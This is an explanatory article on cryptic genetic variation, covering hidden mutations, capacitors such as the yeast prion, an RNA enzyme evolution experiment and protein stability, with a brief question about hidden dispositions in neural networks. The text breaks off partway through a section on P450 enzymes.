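# Cryptic Genetic Variation and Hidden Dispositions in Neural Networks

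## What is cryptic variation, and how does it build up?

Cryptic genetic variation is genetic difference that has little or no effect under usual conditions but produces heritable differences under unusual ones. Two flies may look alike and leave equally many offspring at the temperature their ancestors lived at. If a researcher raises their young in the heat, the young may differ visibly because the parents carried different versions of some gene. Evolutionary biologists had taken up the idea by the early 1940s, because a population that meets a new environment may not last long enough for useful new mutations to arise, and hidden mutations it already carries could let it adapt sooner. Those hidden mutations could also be mostly harmful, and much of the theory is about which to expect.

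### Vocabulary

A genotype is a genetic sequence, and a phenotype is the traits or activity that the sequence produces. In a short RNA molecule, the genotype is the order of the bases, and the phenotype is the shape the molecule folds into. A mutation is neutral if it does not measurably change fitness (roughly, the expected number of offspring) under current conditions. For example, swapping one base of the RNA for another is neutral if the molecule still folds and works as before.

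Standing variation is variation already present in a population, as opposed to new mutations. In humans, well over 1,000 sites in the genome each contribute about a millimeter to height (Paaby and Gibson, 2016, *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics*). Epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. In oldfield mice, a mutation in one gene would make the coat paler, but an allele (a version) of a second gene masks this effect, so the coat stays dark until a further mutation stops the masking (Rajon and Masel, 2012, *Compensatory evolution and the origins of innovations*). Robustness is the tendency of a phenotype to stay the same despite mutations or disturbances. A fly embryo, for example, grows into a normal fly at both 18 and 25 degrees.

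### Silent variants and rising variance

Geneticists use "cryptic genetic variation" in two senses. Molecular geneticists use it for specific DNA differences between individuals that don't affect the phenotype until unusual conditions disturb the system. Quantitative geneticists, who often work from measurements on relatives without knowing which DNA sites matter, use it for a rise in additive genetic variance when a population encounters unusual conditions.

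Additive genetic variance, V_A, is the part of a trait's variance that comes from adding up the effects of single alleles. Parents pass this part on reliably, so it governs how fast selection can change the trait. The change in the trait's average over one generation is the strength of selection times V_A divided by the total variance. For one site with two alleles at frequencies p and q, where each copy of the second allele adds an amount a to the trait, V_A equals 2pqa². Suppose p and q are both one half, and a is zero in cool water and one millimeter in warm water. Then V_A is zero in cool water and half a square millimeter in warm water. This difference comes entirely from the change in a, since no mutation has occurred and the allele frequencies are the same.

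The variance definition is the looser of the two, since it also covers a trait that varied a little before the change and varies a lot after it. But it can miss variants that are very rare or whose effects cancel, because these can show effects in a few individuals without adding much to V_A.

Both senses exclude variation that is silent everywhere, such as a base change that has no effect at any temperature, on any diet or alongside any other genes. They also exclude variants that have the same effect everywhere, which are ordinary visible variation. Cryptic variants lie between these extremes. The conditions that reveal them have been rare or absent in the population's history, so selection has had little chance to act on them. A researcher can show that a variant is cryptic by finding a condition in which it matters. No set of tests can show that a variant is silent everywhere, because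 it may still have an effect in an untested condition.

### How hidden variation comes to light

Cryptic variation is released when genetic differences that were already present but silent begin to have effects. A new environment can cause this. Geneticists call it a gene-by-environment interaction, meaning that an allele's effect depends on the environment. Paaby and Gibson cite work on the nematode worm *C. elegans* that mapped sites where a genetic difference is associated with a difference in a gene's activity. Of 308 sites that act on a gene elsewhere in the genome, 59 percent had temperature-specific effects, compared with 8 percent of 188 sites that act on a nearby gene. Part of that gap could be an artifact, since effects on distant genes tend to be weaker, and a weak effect can easily pass a statistical threshold at one temperature and miss it at another. Even so, a large share of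 genetic influences on gene activity appears to depend on the environment.

Exposing cryptic variation may also require a particular combination of conditions. In *Competition's Role in Shaping Cryptic Genetic Variation*, Terry, Nesta and colleagues (2026) fed shrimp to tadpoles of the Eastern spadefoot, a toad whose relatives have evolved carnivorous tadpoles that live on such a diet. The shrimp exposed hidden variation in the tadpoles' traits only at certain levels of competition with other tadpoles, so an experiment that changed only the diet could have missed it.

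A new genetic background can have the same result. This is a gene-by-gene interaction, in which the allele's effect depends on other genes that have changed through crossing with a different strain, inbreeding or a single mutation of large effect. In oldfield mice, for example, the pale-coat mutation had no visible effect until the masking gene changed.

The two forms of release overlap in living cells. Zan and Carlborg (2020), in *Dynamic genetic architecture of yeast response to environmental perturbation*, reanalyzed the growth of 4,390 yeast strains from crosses on 20 growth media. They focused on 130 interacting sites that together explained between 69 and 100 percent of the additive heritable variation in growth on each medium. When the medium changed, the interactions among these sites changed, and so did each site's individual effect. A change of environment can thus expose an allele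 by changing how other genes affect it.

### How the store fills

In the simplest case, cryptic variation builds up without any special mechanism. A conditionally neutral allele has no effect in the present environment but would have one in another. Its frequency changes only by genetic drift, which is chance variation in which individuals leave offspring. Most such alleles disappear and a few become common, so at any time the population holds a pool of them whose frequencies are rising or falling.

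The amount of cryptic variation in a population depends on the effective population size N_e (the size of an idealized population that would drift as fast as the real one), the mutation rate per site μ, and the share c of mutations that are conditionally neutral. Under the standard theory of neutral evolution, two randomly chosen copies of a stretch of DNA with L sites have an expected 4N_eμL differences, of which 4N_eμLc are cryptic. With N_e at 100,000, μ at one in a hundred million, a million sites and c at one tenth, the expected number of cryptic differences is 400. If the effective population size falls to a tenth of that and stays there, the number eventually falls to 40. Recovery after a bottleneck takes on the order of N_e generations, so a species that has recently been through one may have little cryptic variation even if its population is now large.

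The share c is the hardest of the three to determine, and it depends on how genes interact. *Genetic and environmental factors affecting cryptic variations in gene regulatory networks* (Iwasaki, Tsuda and Kawata, 2013) describes a simulation of 100,000 asexual individuals. Each had a network of 20 genes that switch one another on and off, and the activity of four of those genes was its phenotype. Selection favored a set optimum in each environment they met. The researchers copied one well-adapted individual to make a uniform population, let it evolve for 20,000 generations and then exposed it to an unfamiliar signal. They divided the space of possible phenotypes into cells and measured cryptic variation as the difference between the number of cells occupied before and after the exposure.

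Stronger selection for the old optimum reduced the visible share of the genetic variation but did not deplete the hidden variation. Less hidden variation built up when each individual experienced more environments in its lifetime, as expected if selection can act in each familiar environment. Larger networks held more hidden variation. The count of cells measures only how far phenotypes spread out in the new environment, not whether any of the new phenotypes would be useful.

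A cryptic allele can become common through selection on its other effects, as well as through drift. Duveau and Félix, in *Role of Pleiotropy in the Evolution of a Cryptic Developmental Variation* (2012), traced hidden variation in how *C. elegans* forms its vulva to a change in the gene *nath-10*. That change also alters sperm number and the rate of egg laying, and it gives worms a strong competitive advantage in the laboratory. The allele probably spread for those reasons, and its silent effect on the vulva spread with it. An allele that selection favors in one habitat can also persist in a neighboring habitat where it has no effect, because migration keeps resupplying it.

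Recessive alleles are a more familiar kind of cryptic variation. An organism with two copies of each gene shows the effect of a recessive allele only if both copies carry it, and when the allele is rare, almost no one has two. Suppose a mutation arises at a rate μ of one in a million copies per generation and reduces fitness by a fraction s of one tenth in individuals with two copies. If it is fully recessive, mutation and selection balance at a frequency of √(μ/s), or about 0.3 percent. If one copy causes half the loss of fitness, they balance at 2μ/s, or 0.002 percent. The recessive allele is therefore more than 150 times as common. About one individual in 160 carries a single copy, while only one in 100,000 has two. Inbreeding exposes the allele's effect by making individuals with two copies more common.

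Stabilizing selection, which favors an intermediate phenotype over departures in either direction, may also favor genes that dampen those departures. New mutations can then accumulate because their effects are too small for selection to remove them. The British biologist Conrad Waddington proposed this in the 1940s and supported it with experiments on heat-shocked flies.

### Capacitors

A capacitor is a gene that hides the effects of mutations elsewhere until its own function is impaired. The name comes from the electrical component that stores charge and releases it all at once. The best-known example is Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins keep their shape. Masel's explainer *Q&A* (2013) begins instead with a yeast protein whose mechanism is easier to follow.

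Yeast cells build proteins by reading a gene three letters at a time until they reach a stop codon, a triplet that marks the end. The protein Sup35 helps the cell stop there. Sup35 can also fold into a prion called [PSI+], which clumps together and leaves less working Sup35 in the cell. The cell then sometimes reads past the stop codon and adds extra amino acids to the protein. The DNA beyond the stop codon determines which amino acids are added, and it has been free to collect mutations because the cell rarely reads it. Two strains that grow alike without the prion can therefore differ once they have it.

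Daughter cells inherit the prion through the cell fluid, so the new phenotype lasts for some generations. If the phenotype is useful, selection can favor mutations that make it permanent, such as one that destroys the stop codon. After that, the yeast can lose the prion and keep the phenotype. Stress makes the switch to [PSI+] more likely. Masel compares this to annual plants, which keep some seeds dormant as insurance against a bad season. Most of the time [PSI+] is probably bad for yeast, which fits its rarity in wild strains.

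Biologists have since reported similar behavior in chromatin regulators (proteins that control how cells pack their DNA), in prions and in DNA methylation, a chemical marking of genes, according to the review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*. They have not settled how far any of this machinery evolved in order to buffer mutations. The 2024 review *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* calls the idea highly contested. Some biologists think robustness is a by-product of how biological networks are built, because most proteins interact with few others and so most failures stay local. Others think selection produced the buffering.

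Simulations can support the second view. In one model from *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms* (2023), a population carried eight alleles that set different levels of robustness, and under a constant optimum the most robust allele took over in all 20 runs. That version of the model completely linked the robustness gene to the genes it protected, which favors this result because the allele is always inherited with the mutations it hides.

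Richardson, Uppendahl and colleagues, in *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis with, but Does Not Increase Robustness to, New Mutations* (2013), argue that when impairing a gene reveals hidden variation, this does not show that the intact gene makes the organism robust to mutations in general. They point out that at the time nobody had shown that having any specific gene product gives more protection against naturally occurring mutations than lacking it. Natural populations have already lost many of the mutations that do harm when the gene works, but have kept those it conceals. Removing the gene exposes the concealed mutations, while most of the variants that its loss would have hidden are already gone. The intact gene can therefore look like a buffer even if a broken one hides just as many *new* mutations, though different ones. Masel accordingly prefers to define capacitors as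 genes with many epistatic interactions, and keeps the name "potentiator" for the opposite case, a gene that brings out variation its loss would hide.

### Potential within a single genome

All these routes store hidden variation as differences between individuals. Rajon and Masel argue that most of the useful potential may instead lie in differences between sites within one genome. In their model, a trait is the sum of the effects of ten sequences, each multiplied by a fraction ρ because the cell rarely expresses the sequence. A mutation that slightly raises the trait can persist if a mutation at another site slightly lowers it. Over 50 million simulated generations, the unscaled effects grow large in both directions, while the scaled sum stays near the optimum. If one sequence then becomes fully expressed, the trait changes by (1 − ρ) times that sequence's effect, so the size and direction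 of the change depend on which sequence it is.

To compare the two sources, Rajon and Masel measured how far apart two such jumps land when both start from the same genotype, and divided this by the distance between jumps that start anywhere in the population. Once ρ fell below one tenth, the ratio came close to 1, so a population of identical clones would have had nearly the same range of new phenotypes within reach. Strictly speaking, this potential is not cryptic genetic variation, which requires a difference between genotypes. The result depends on having many sequences behind each trait. With only one, the ratio is zero by construction, and single proteins and RNA molecules, on which most of the laboratory work is done, are closer to that case.

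### Why the store might be better than random

Relaxed selection lets harmful alleles accumulate along with potentially useful ones. If many of the hidden alleles are lethal, revealing them would be disastrous, because a useful allele cannot help an individual that also carries a lethal one. Masel (2006), in *Cryptic Genetic Variation Is Enriched for Potential Adaptations*, addressed this problem with a model in which the hidden alleles are only partly shielded from selection.

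Her 2013 explainer sets out the reasoning. Selection works well against an allele when its harm, s, exceeds 1/N_e. Below that threshold, drift determines the allele's fate. Most new mutations either destroy something or change it slightly, with few in between, and adaptation draws only on the slight changes. Suppose hidden alleles are always slightly exposed, because the cell expresses them a little or because the revealing condition occurs once in a long while. An allele whose full effect is s is then under selection of about ρs, where ρ is the degree of exposure. Take a population with N_e of one million and ρ of one in a thousand. A lethal allele, with s equal to 1, is under selection of 0.001, a thousand times the threshold, and disappears. An allele that would reduce fitness by one part in ten thousand if fully expressed is under selection of one in ten million, well below the threshold,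 and drifts. Slight exposure is therefore enough to remove the destructive alleles while leaving those with slight effects.

Weeding out lethal alleles before release helps more when adaptation needs several changes at once. Suppose that release exposes ten alleles in one individual. If half of all stored alleles are lethal, the chance that none of the ten is lethal is about one in a thousand. If only one in twenty is lethal, the chance is about 60 percent. Griswold and Masel, in *Complex Adaptations Can Drive the Evolution of the Capacitor* (2009), call this weeding "pre-selection" and use it to help explain why yeast might keep the ability to switch its prion on.

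The argument assumes that alleles harmful in every environment are, on average, much more harmful than those that might be useful in some future one. The gap between the two clusters of mutations makes this plausible for yeast proteins, but it is less obvious for traits controlled by thousands of small effects. The argument also depends on how often exposure occurs, since variation cannot accumulate if exposure is too frequent, and lethal alleles remain if it never happens. Even when selection does remove harmful alleles, it removes only the worst ones and does not favor alleles that suit the coming environment, because nothing in the past could have tested them for that.

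### When robustness helps adaptation

If robustness lets hidden variation build up, robust populations might adapt faster. But robustness also means fewer mutations have any effect, including useful ones, which could slow adaptation. *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation* (Draghi, Parsons and colleagues, 2010) showed when robustness speeds up adaptation and when it slows it down.

Their model has a population of N individuals, each of which mutates with probability μ when it reproduces. A mutation is neutral with probability q, so q measures robustness. Otherwise, the mutation gives the offspring one of the K phenotypes accessible from its parent's genotype. These K are drawn at random from P possible phenotypes. A neutral mutation doesn't change the phenotype, but it redraws the K accessible ones. At first every alternative phenotype is lethal. Then the environment changes and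 one of the P phenotypes becomes the fittest. The quantity of interest is the time until that phenotype appears in the population.

When K equals P, every genotype can reach every phenotype, so redrawing the list makes no difference and robustness only slows adaptation. With the values from Draghi and colleagues' simulations (N = 10,000, μ = 0.001 and P = 100), ten mutations occur per generation, and each non-neutral one has a 1 in 100 chance of being the right one. The average wait is therefore 10/(1 − q) generations, which is 10 with no robustness and 100 when q is 0.9.

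Now let K be 5, with P still at 100. A given genotype has only a 5 percent chance of being one mutation away from the right phenotype. If nearly all mutations kill, the population consists of a few common genotypes, and very likely none of them is adaptable in this sense. The population must wait first for a neutral mutation that puts the right phenotype within reach, and then for the useful mutation itself. A more robust population holds many neutral genotypes, each with its own 5 percent chance. Among twenty of them, the chance that at least one is adaptable is 64 percent. In the equation, as q rises, the supply of adaptable individuals grows in proportion to q, but the rate at which each one produces the right phenotype shrinks in proportion to 1 − q. Adaptation is therefore fastest at an intermediate q, and the best q rises as K becomes smaller relative to P.

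Simulations of 10,000 runs for each setting matched the formula. The pattern also held when Draghi and colleagues relaxed their strongest assumptions, for example by letting a neutral mutation redraw only part of the list, or by making the alternative phenotypes harmful but not fatal. Larger populations and higher mutation rates brought the relation closer to the naive expectation that robustness delays adaptation, presumably because a large population already contains adaptable individuals.

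Draghi and colleagues tested whether K is smaller than P for RNA, using software that predicts how a sequence folds. For molecules 40 bases long, a genotype could reach about 19 other shapes by one mutation, out of more than 60,000, and a neutral mutation replaced about 30 percent of those reachable shapes. Simulated RNA populations adapted fastest at intermediate robustness. The folding was computed rather than measured in real molecules, and shape is only a stand-in for function, but the gap between 19 and 60,000 is large enough that K could still be smaller than P even if these estimates were far off.

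The neutral alleles in this model have no effect by themselves, even after the environment changes, but they alter what the next mutation can do. In Masel's model and in the yeast prion, by contrast, the stored alleles take effect as soon as something uncovers them, without a further mutation. Experiments on hidden variation often involve both mechanisms at once, and a population that adapts quickly after a change may be using either.

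### The same question for neural networks

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs on the training data are from the desired ones. The random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network was trained on and those it later receives. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network, usually on a smaller dataset. A disposition is what a network would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions have occurred. Two networks trained from different seeds can reach the same loss and give nearly the same answers on the training data even though their weights are quite different. Do such networks also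 differ in their dispositions, and do new inputs, further training or narrow fine-tuning then bring out those differences as different behavior or goals?

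## How did hidden mutations speed the adaptation of an RNA enzyme?

Whether hidden mutations speed up adaptation is easier to test in single molecules than in whole organisms, because biologists seldom know all the DNA differences behind an organism's traits. Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner (2011), in *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme*, let populations of an RNA enzyme accumulate mutations while selecting only for its original activity. They then changed the task and compared these populations with one that had not gone through this first stage. When the gap was widest, the populations with hidden variation were adapting six to eight times as fast.

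### The enzyme and the selection cycle

An RNA enzyme, or ribozyme, is an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction. The one in this experiment comes from the bacterium *Azoarcus*, where it sits inside a longer RNA molecule and cuts itself out. In a test tube it also cuts a separate short RNA strand, the substrate, and joins part of that strand to its own end. Its genotype is a sequence of about 200 bases. The phenotype the researchers tracked was its activity, the share of molecules that react with the substrate in an hour.

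Hayden and colleagues chose this ribozyme because it is unusually stable. It still works at 80 °C and in concentrated urea, which unfolds most RNA. A mutation often makes the folded shape slightly less stable, but a very stable molecule can lose some stability and still work. They therefore expected many mutations to have little or no effect on activity.

Each generation was one laboratory cycle. About ten trillion ribozymes spent an hour with the substrate at 37 °C, and those that reacted ended up with a piece of it attached. The researchers copied the RNA into DNA using a primer, a short starter strand, that binds to the attached piece, so only molecules that had reacted were copied. They then amplified the DNA and transcribed it back into RNA for the next cycle. Mutations came from copying errors, and the researchers controlled their number by using either an error-prone copying reaction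 or a standard one.

### Ten generations on the old substrate

In the first phase, two populations, line A and line B, went through ten generations of error-prone copying, which added about one mutation per molecule per generation. The substrate was the ribozyme's usual one, so selection favored only the old activity. The only difference was that line B's tube also contained formamide, which destabilizes RNA about as much as raising the temperature by 13.5 degrees.

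Activity did not differ significantly between the first and last generations in either line, but the sequences had changed a great deal. Of the roughly 2,700 molecules the researchers sequenced per generation, fewer than 1 percent still had the original sequence by generation ten. Mutations had accumulated at 35 positions in line A and 19 in line B. The lower number in line B is consistent with the effect of formamide, which reduced how much stability its molecules could lose and still work.

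Selection was removing mutations throughout. Hayden, Bratulic and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Stabilizing and Directional Selection on Phenotypic and Genotypic Variation*, found an average of 5.16 mutations per molecule in a population from the eighth generation, although copying had introduced about eight. They also measured 19 molecules from that population individually. On average, 28 percent of the RNA reacted, compared with 27 percent for the wild type (the original sequence), with a standard deviation across the 19 molecules of about 30 percent of the mean. Part of that spread must be measurement error, but the similar averages do not show that every molecule in the population was as active as the wild type.

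### Eight generations on a new substrate

In the second phase, the researchers used a substrate with the same sequence but a sulfur atom in place of an oxygen at the bond the ribozyme cuts. The wild type cuts this bond less well, with 21 percent reacting in an hour. Two new lines, New-A and New-B, each started from about ten trillion molecules of generation ten. The control, New-WT, started from the same number of molecules from the pool used to begin the first phase. All three went through eight generations under identical conditions, with standard copying that added only about 0.16 mutations per molecule per generation.

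Every line improved. Hayden and colleagues calculated the rate of adaptation as the percentage increase in activity divided by the number of generations. At generation five, the rate was 19.5 for New-A, 15.5 for New-B and 2.5 for the control. By then, activity had risen by nearly 98 percent in New-A and 78 percent in New-B, but by only 12.5 percent in the control. New-A and New-B had thus adapted about eight and six times as fast as the control, but these are the most favorable ratios in the experiment because the difference was greatest at generation five.

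### Azo*

The genotype that spread fastest in New-B had four mutations, at positions 32, 53, 89 and 179. The researchers named it Azo*. By generation eight, 23 percent of the population carried all four mutations, and most of the rest carried some of them.

They then synthesized Azo* and compared it with the wild type on the new substrate. The fraction reacted after t minutes follows F = A(1 − e^(−kt)), where A is the fraction that eventually reacts and k is the rate constant. For Azo*, k was 0.46 per minute and A was 41 percent, compared with 0.20 per minute and 23 percent for the wild type. So the genotype that took over was better at the new task, and much of New-B's gain came from it.

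Individually, the four mutations had given no such advantage on the old substrate. The researchers put each one alone into the wild type and tested it under the old conditions. The mutation at position 179 raised activity by 14 percent, which was not statistically significant. The other three lowered it by 17, 28 and 33 percent, and only the 33 percent drop was significant. With so few repeat measurements, a real loss of 28 percent can easily fail to reach significance, so it is safer to call these mutations neutral or slightly harmful than just neutral. None of the four became much more common during the first phase.

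About a tenth of the molecules sampled from lines A and B at generation ten carried at least one of the Azo* mutations, and a good number in line B carried two or three. No sampled molecule in either line had all four. In the first generation of the control, less than 1% of sampled molecules had two of the mutations, and none had three.

### Near a solution, or already there?

Rough arithmetic shows why having two or three of the four mutations made such a difference. Standard copying makes an error at about one base in a thousand per generation. Since an error can produce any of three other bases, a particular mutation appears in about one copy in 3,000. A molecule with three of the Azo* mutations needs only one more error to complete the set, which happens often in a population of ten trillion. An unmutated molecule has about a one in 80 trillion chance of gaining all four at once. Otherwise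 it must gain them one by one, and selection helps little when single mutations bring little or no benefit.

On this account, the hidden variation had brought part of the population close to a solution to the new task, and a further mutation then produced the solution. Draghi and colleagues' model has the same mechanism, but the yeast prion's mechanism needs no further mutation.

The data don't separate the two possibilities as cleanly as the account suggests. A genotype present in one molecule in ten thousand would number a billion molecules, but a sample of 2,700 would probably miss it. In New-A, Azo* rose from 1.1 percent to 8 percent over the eight generations, at a relative fitness of 1.35, leaving about 1.35 copies for every copy its competitors left. A genotype that had only just arisen by mutation should have started lower than 1.1 percent. Some Azo* molecules may well have been in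 line A before the substrate changed, in numbers too small to detect. In that case, the change of substrate favored a genotype that part of the population already had.

### A winner that cannot work alone

A different genotype, AzoΔ, spread fastest in New-A. It had lost seven bases (positions 47 to 53) and gained seven point mutations elsewhere, and it reached 31 percent of the population by generation eight. When the researchers synthesized it and tested it alone, it showed no activity on the new substrate.

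The researchers suspected that AzoΔ could not fold properly by itself but could form a working complex with other ribozymes. To test this, they labeled AzoΔ with radioactive phosphorus and mixed it with unlabeled wild type or unlabeled Azo*, so that any reaction they detected had to come from AzoΔ. It reacted in both mixtures. Since the selection procedure copies any molecule with a piece of substrate attached, AzoΔ could spread as long as active ribozymes surrounded it.

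Closeness to Azo* explains New-B's speed well but New-A's only in part. New-A was the fastest line, yet Azo* made up only 8 percent of its final population. Its most common genotype, AzoΔ, did well only alongside other kinds of molecule. AzoΔ also wasn't a step toward Azo*, because its deletion removes position 53, where one of the four Azo* mutations belongs. Hidden variation may have helped New-A by supplying many kinds of molecule, including AzoΔ.

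### How much the comparison can bear

The experiment had two lines with hidden variation and one control. Thousands of sequences per line describe each run in detail, but they don't measure how much repeated runs would differ, and a second control might have reached a good genotype sooner. The two lines with hidden variation did reach a similar speed, though only one had formamide in its first phase.

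The control also carried some mutations. Its starting pool had been through one round of error-prone copying, so its molecules had about one mutation each, and only about a third would have had none. If anything, this makes the measured advantage of hidden variation too small. The measured advantage could also be too large, because lines A and B had spent ten generations in the selection procedure before the second phase began, and any adaptation to the copying steps themselves would have helped them but not the control.

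The new task was also close to the old one. The substrate differed by one atom, and the wild type could already perform the new task at a reduced rate. The result is good evidence that hidden variation can speed the improvement of a weak activity, but we can infer little from it about activities that the ribozyme lacks altogether.

The control's fastest-rising genotype had changes at positions 53 and 179, two of the four Azo* sites, and a relative fitness of 2.15, against 1.82 for Azo* in New-B. The two figures are not directly comparable, because each measures a genotype against the competitors in its own line, and the control's competitors were mostly close to the wild type. But the control was evolving toward similar sequences from further away. Sequencing found no Azo* in the control in the first three generations and only three molecules in generation eight. Hidden variation seems to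 have helped New-B reach sooner the kind of sequences that the control would probably have reached later. According to *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, researchers have since reported a similar advantage for a fluorescent protein.

### What the head start cost

*Environmental Change Exposes Beneficial Epistatic Interactions in a Catalytic RNA* (2012) covers every combination of the four Azo* mutations in three environments. The way the mutations interacted depended on the environment, so some variants that were neutral or harmful in one environment were beneficial in another. The gain in activity came with a loss of structural stability.

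Hayden, Weikert and Wagner (2012) measured that loss in *Directional Selection Causes Decanalization in a Group I Ribozyme*. The main part of the wild type's structure unfolds at 51.6 °C, and that of Azo* at 45.4 °C. When they added about one random mutation per molecule, the wild type kept 78 percent of its activity and Azo* only 65 percent. The adaptation had reduced the stability that allowed mutations to stay hidden. A population made up entirely of Azo* would tolerate fewer new mutations, so it would probably build up hidden variation more slowly.

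The effect of hidden mutations also depends on which environmental change comes next. The *Azoarcus* ribozyme has a catalytic module that does the chemistry and a scaffold that helps it fold. Hayden, Bendixsen and Wagner (2015), in *Intramolecular phenotypic capacitance in a modular RNA molecule*, made a pool of ribozymes with about six random mutations each and put it through one round of selection at different concentrations of magnesium, which RNA needs in order to fold. Many scaffold mutations did no harm at 25 millimolar, the concentration used in the earlier evolution experiments, but selection removed most of them at 2 millimolar. The surviving molecules most often had five mutations at the high concentration and three at the low one.

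In one variant, three mutations were each nearly neutral alone at the high magnesium concentration, and only the three together made the enzyme sensitive to magnesium. The scaffold therefore works rather like a capacitor inside a single molecule, hiding the mutations' effects until low magnesium impairs it, and in this case the released effects were harmful. A population with many such mutations would have a head start in adapting to a new substrate but would do worse if magnesium ran short.

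### Where two functions meet

A genotype network is the set of all genotypes that share a phenotype and are connected by single mutations. During the first phase, lines A and B spread out over the network for the old activity. The new substrate differed only slightly from the old one. Whether spreading out in this way would also help with a quite different function depends largely on how close the network for that function comes to the old one.

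Bendixsen, Collet and colleagues (2019), in *Genotype network intersections promote evolutionary innovation*, examined a place where two such networks meet. One belongs to a ribozyme from the hepatitis delta virus (HDV) that cuts itself, and the other to a ligase, a ribozyme that joins RNA strands. The two ribozymes fold into very different shapes. The researchers picked a good version of each, only 14 mutations apart, made all 2^14 (16,384) combinations of those differences, and measured both activities in every one.

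All 16,384 sequences showed some ligase activity, and 9,032 also cut themselves. The researchers had built the set around a sequence known to do both, and most of the dual-function sequences were very poor at both tasks, some near the limit of detection. The distance between the ligase and self-cleaving networks depends on how active a sequence must be to count as working. The networks are about seven mutations apart on average if a sequence must match the activity of the reference ribozymes, but most sequences are one or two mutations from the other network if 10 percent of that activity is enough.

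Bendixsen and colleagues simulated the evolution of these molecules in populations of 1,000 individuals, with fitness based on the measured activities. Populations that started as good HDV ribozymes and were selected for ligase activity often reached the best ligase sequence. In the reverse direction, every population remained stuck at very low fitness for all 1,000 generations. The HDV landscape has 982 peaks, meaning sequences that are fitter than all their one-mutation neighbors, while the ligase landscape has 68. A population can stay on a peak for a long time because any single mutation lowers its fitness.

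In the runs toward ligase activity, the number of mutations between the starting sequence and the best one did not predict the speed of adaptation. Speed depended instead on whether a path of improving steps led out of the starting neighborhood. Simulated populations adapted faster if they drifted neutrally before the switch, and longer drift helped more. After 400 generations of drift, some populations reached the best HDV sequence, which none had done without drift. But drift also left some populations on lower peaks than those that undrifted populations reached.

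Whether real populations can drift far enough for this to matter probably depends on the ribozyme. In *Limits of Neutral Drift*, Petrie and Joyce (2014) tried to make drift as easy as possible for two ligase ribozymes. They raised the mutation rate to about one base in a hundred per round of copying, and they started each population from a single molecule in its own droplet of water in oil so that it didn't compete with the original. The populations still stayed within a modest number of mutations of their starting sequences, and Petrie and Joyce concluded that these ligases have no extensive neutral network that they can easily reach.

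In *Evolution of the substrate specificity of an RNA ligase ribozyme*, DasGupta, Weiss and colleagues (2024) had more success with a different ligase and method. They randomized part of its sequence, which gave about eight mutations per molecule, and selected for the ability to use a substrate with a different chemical group at its end. The partly randomized pool had weak but detectable activity on the new substrate from the start, whereas a fully random pool had none after three days. Six rounds of selection produced a ribozyme 28 mutations away from its parent, with a new structure, that could use both substrates. The researchers then connected the two ribozymes through a series of single mutations, with every intermediate working on the old substrate or on both. The evolving molecules had not needed to follow this path, which was found afterward, because the initial randomization had already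 taken them part of the way.

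## What do proteins show about stability, drift and new functions?

Mutations in the *Azoarcus* ribozyme could stay hidden because it was more stable than its task required. Proteins can have spare stability too, and biologists have compared proteins that do the same work but have different amounts of it. They have also found another kind of hidden variation, in activities that are not under selection.

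### The stability threshold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually has to fold into a particular shape before it can work. Its folding stability, ΔG, is the difference in free energy between the unfolded and folded forms, and a larger ΔG means a more stable protein. Each molecule keeps switching between the two forms. The share folded at any moment is 1/(1 + e^(−ΔG/RT)), where RT is about 0.62 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) at body temperature. Lowering the stability from 5 to 3 kcal/mol reduces the folded share only from 99.97 to 99.2 percent, but lowering it from 1 to −1 kcal/mol reduces the share from 84 to 16 percent.

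The threshold model turns this curve into a step. A protein works if its stability is above some limit and fails otherwise. Most mutations reduce stability, and selection acts on the protein's function, not on any stability beyond the limit.

In this example with invented numbers, a protein fails if its stability falls below 1 kcal/mol. Protein A has a stability of 2.2 kcal/mol and protein B has 5.2, so A can lose 1.2 before it fails and B can lose 4.2. Half of all mutations reduce stability by 0.5, 30 percent by 2 and 20 percent by 5, and the effects of multiple mutations are additive.

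| Random mutations | Mutants of A that still work | Mutants of B that still work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 64% |
| 3 | 0% | 35% |

Now suppose that a mutation can give the protein a new activity but lowers its stability by 3 kcal/mol. With the mutation, A no longer folds, so the new activity never appears. B gains the activity and still has a stability of 2.2 kcal/mol, the same as A had before the mutation. This is an example of epistasis. The difference between A and B is also cryptic, because they do their usual work equally well and differ only in how further mutations affect them.

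According to the 2022 review *Engineering Strategies to Overcome the Stability–Function Trade-Off in Proteins*, protein engineers call this tolerance "threshold robustness" and often start from a very stable protein to take advantage of it. Natural proteins tend to have little stability to spare. Very stable sequences are rare, and because extra stability brings no selective advantage, mutations reduce it until the protein is close to the minimum it needs.

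### Two versions of one enzyme

In *Protein stability promotes evolvability*, Bloom, Labthavikul and colleagues (2006) first tested the model on a computer. Their simulated protein was a chain of 20 amino acids on a flat grid, short enough that they could calculate its stability exactly by summing over all of its nearly 42 million possible shapes. They made two versions that bound a target molecule equally well, one three times as far above the stability limit as the other. Then they screened 1,500 random mutants of each for better binding to each of four new targets. Of the more stable version's mutants, 46 percent still folded, compared with 35 percent of the other's. The gap in improved mutants was much wider, with 56 from the more stable version and 15 from the other, because the mutations that improved binding tended to reduce stability more than the average tolerated mutation did.

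They then tested real enzymes. Cytochrome P450s are a large family of enzymes, many of which attach oxygen to other molecules. P450 BM3 is a bacterial member that normally works on fatty acids. The researchers had two laboratory-evolved versions with about the same activity as each other on every substrate in the study, but one had evolved further under selection for heat resistance. Inactivating half of the enzyme in ten minutes took 47 °C for the less stable version and 62 °C for the more stable one. The two differed at 8 of 464 amino acids.

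The researchers copied both genes under the same error-prone conditions, which introduced about 4.5 DNA changes per gene, and examined 522 mutants of each version. Among mutants of the more stable version, 61 percent kept at least half the parent's amount of folded protein, compared with 33 percent for the less stable version. Nearly all the mutants that still folded also kept at least half the original activity, so mutations that destroyed the enzyme's function usually did so by preventing folding.

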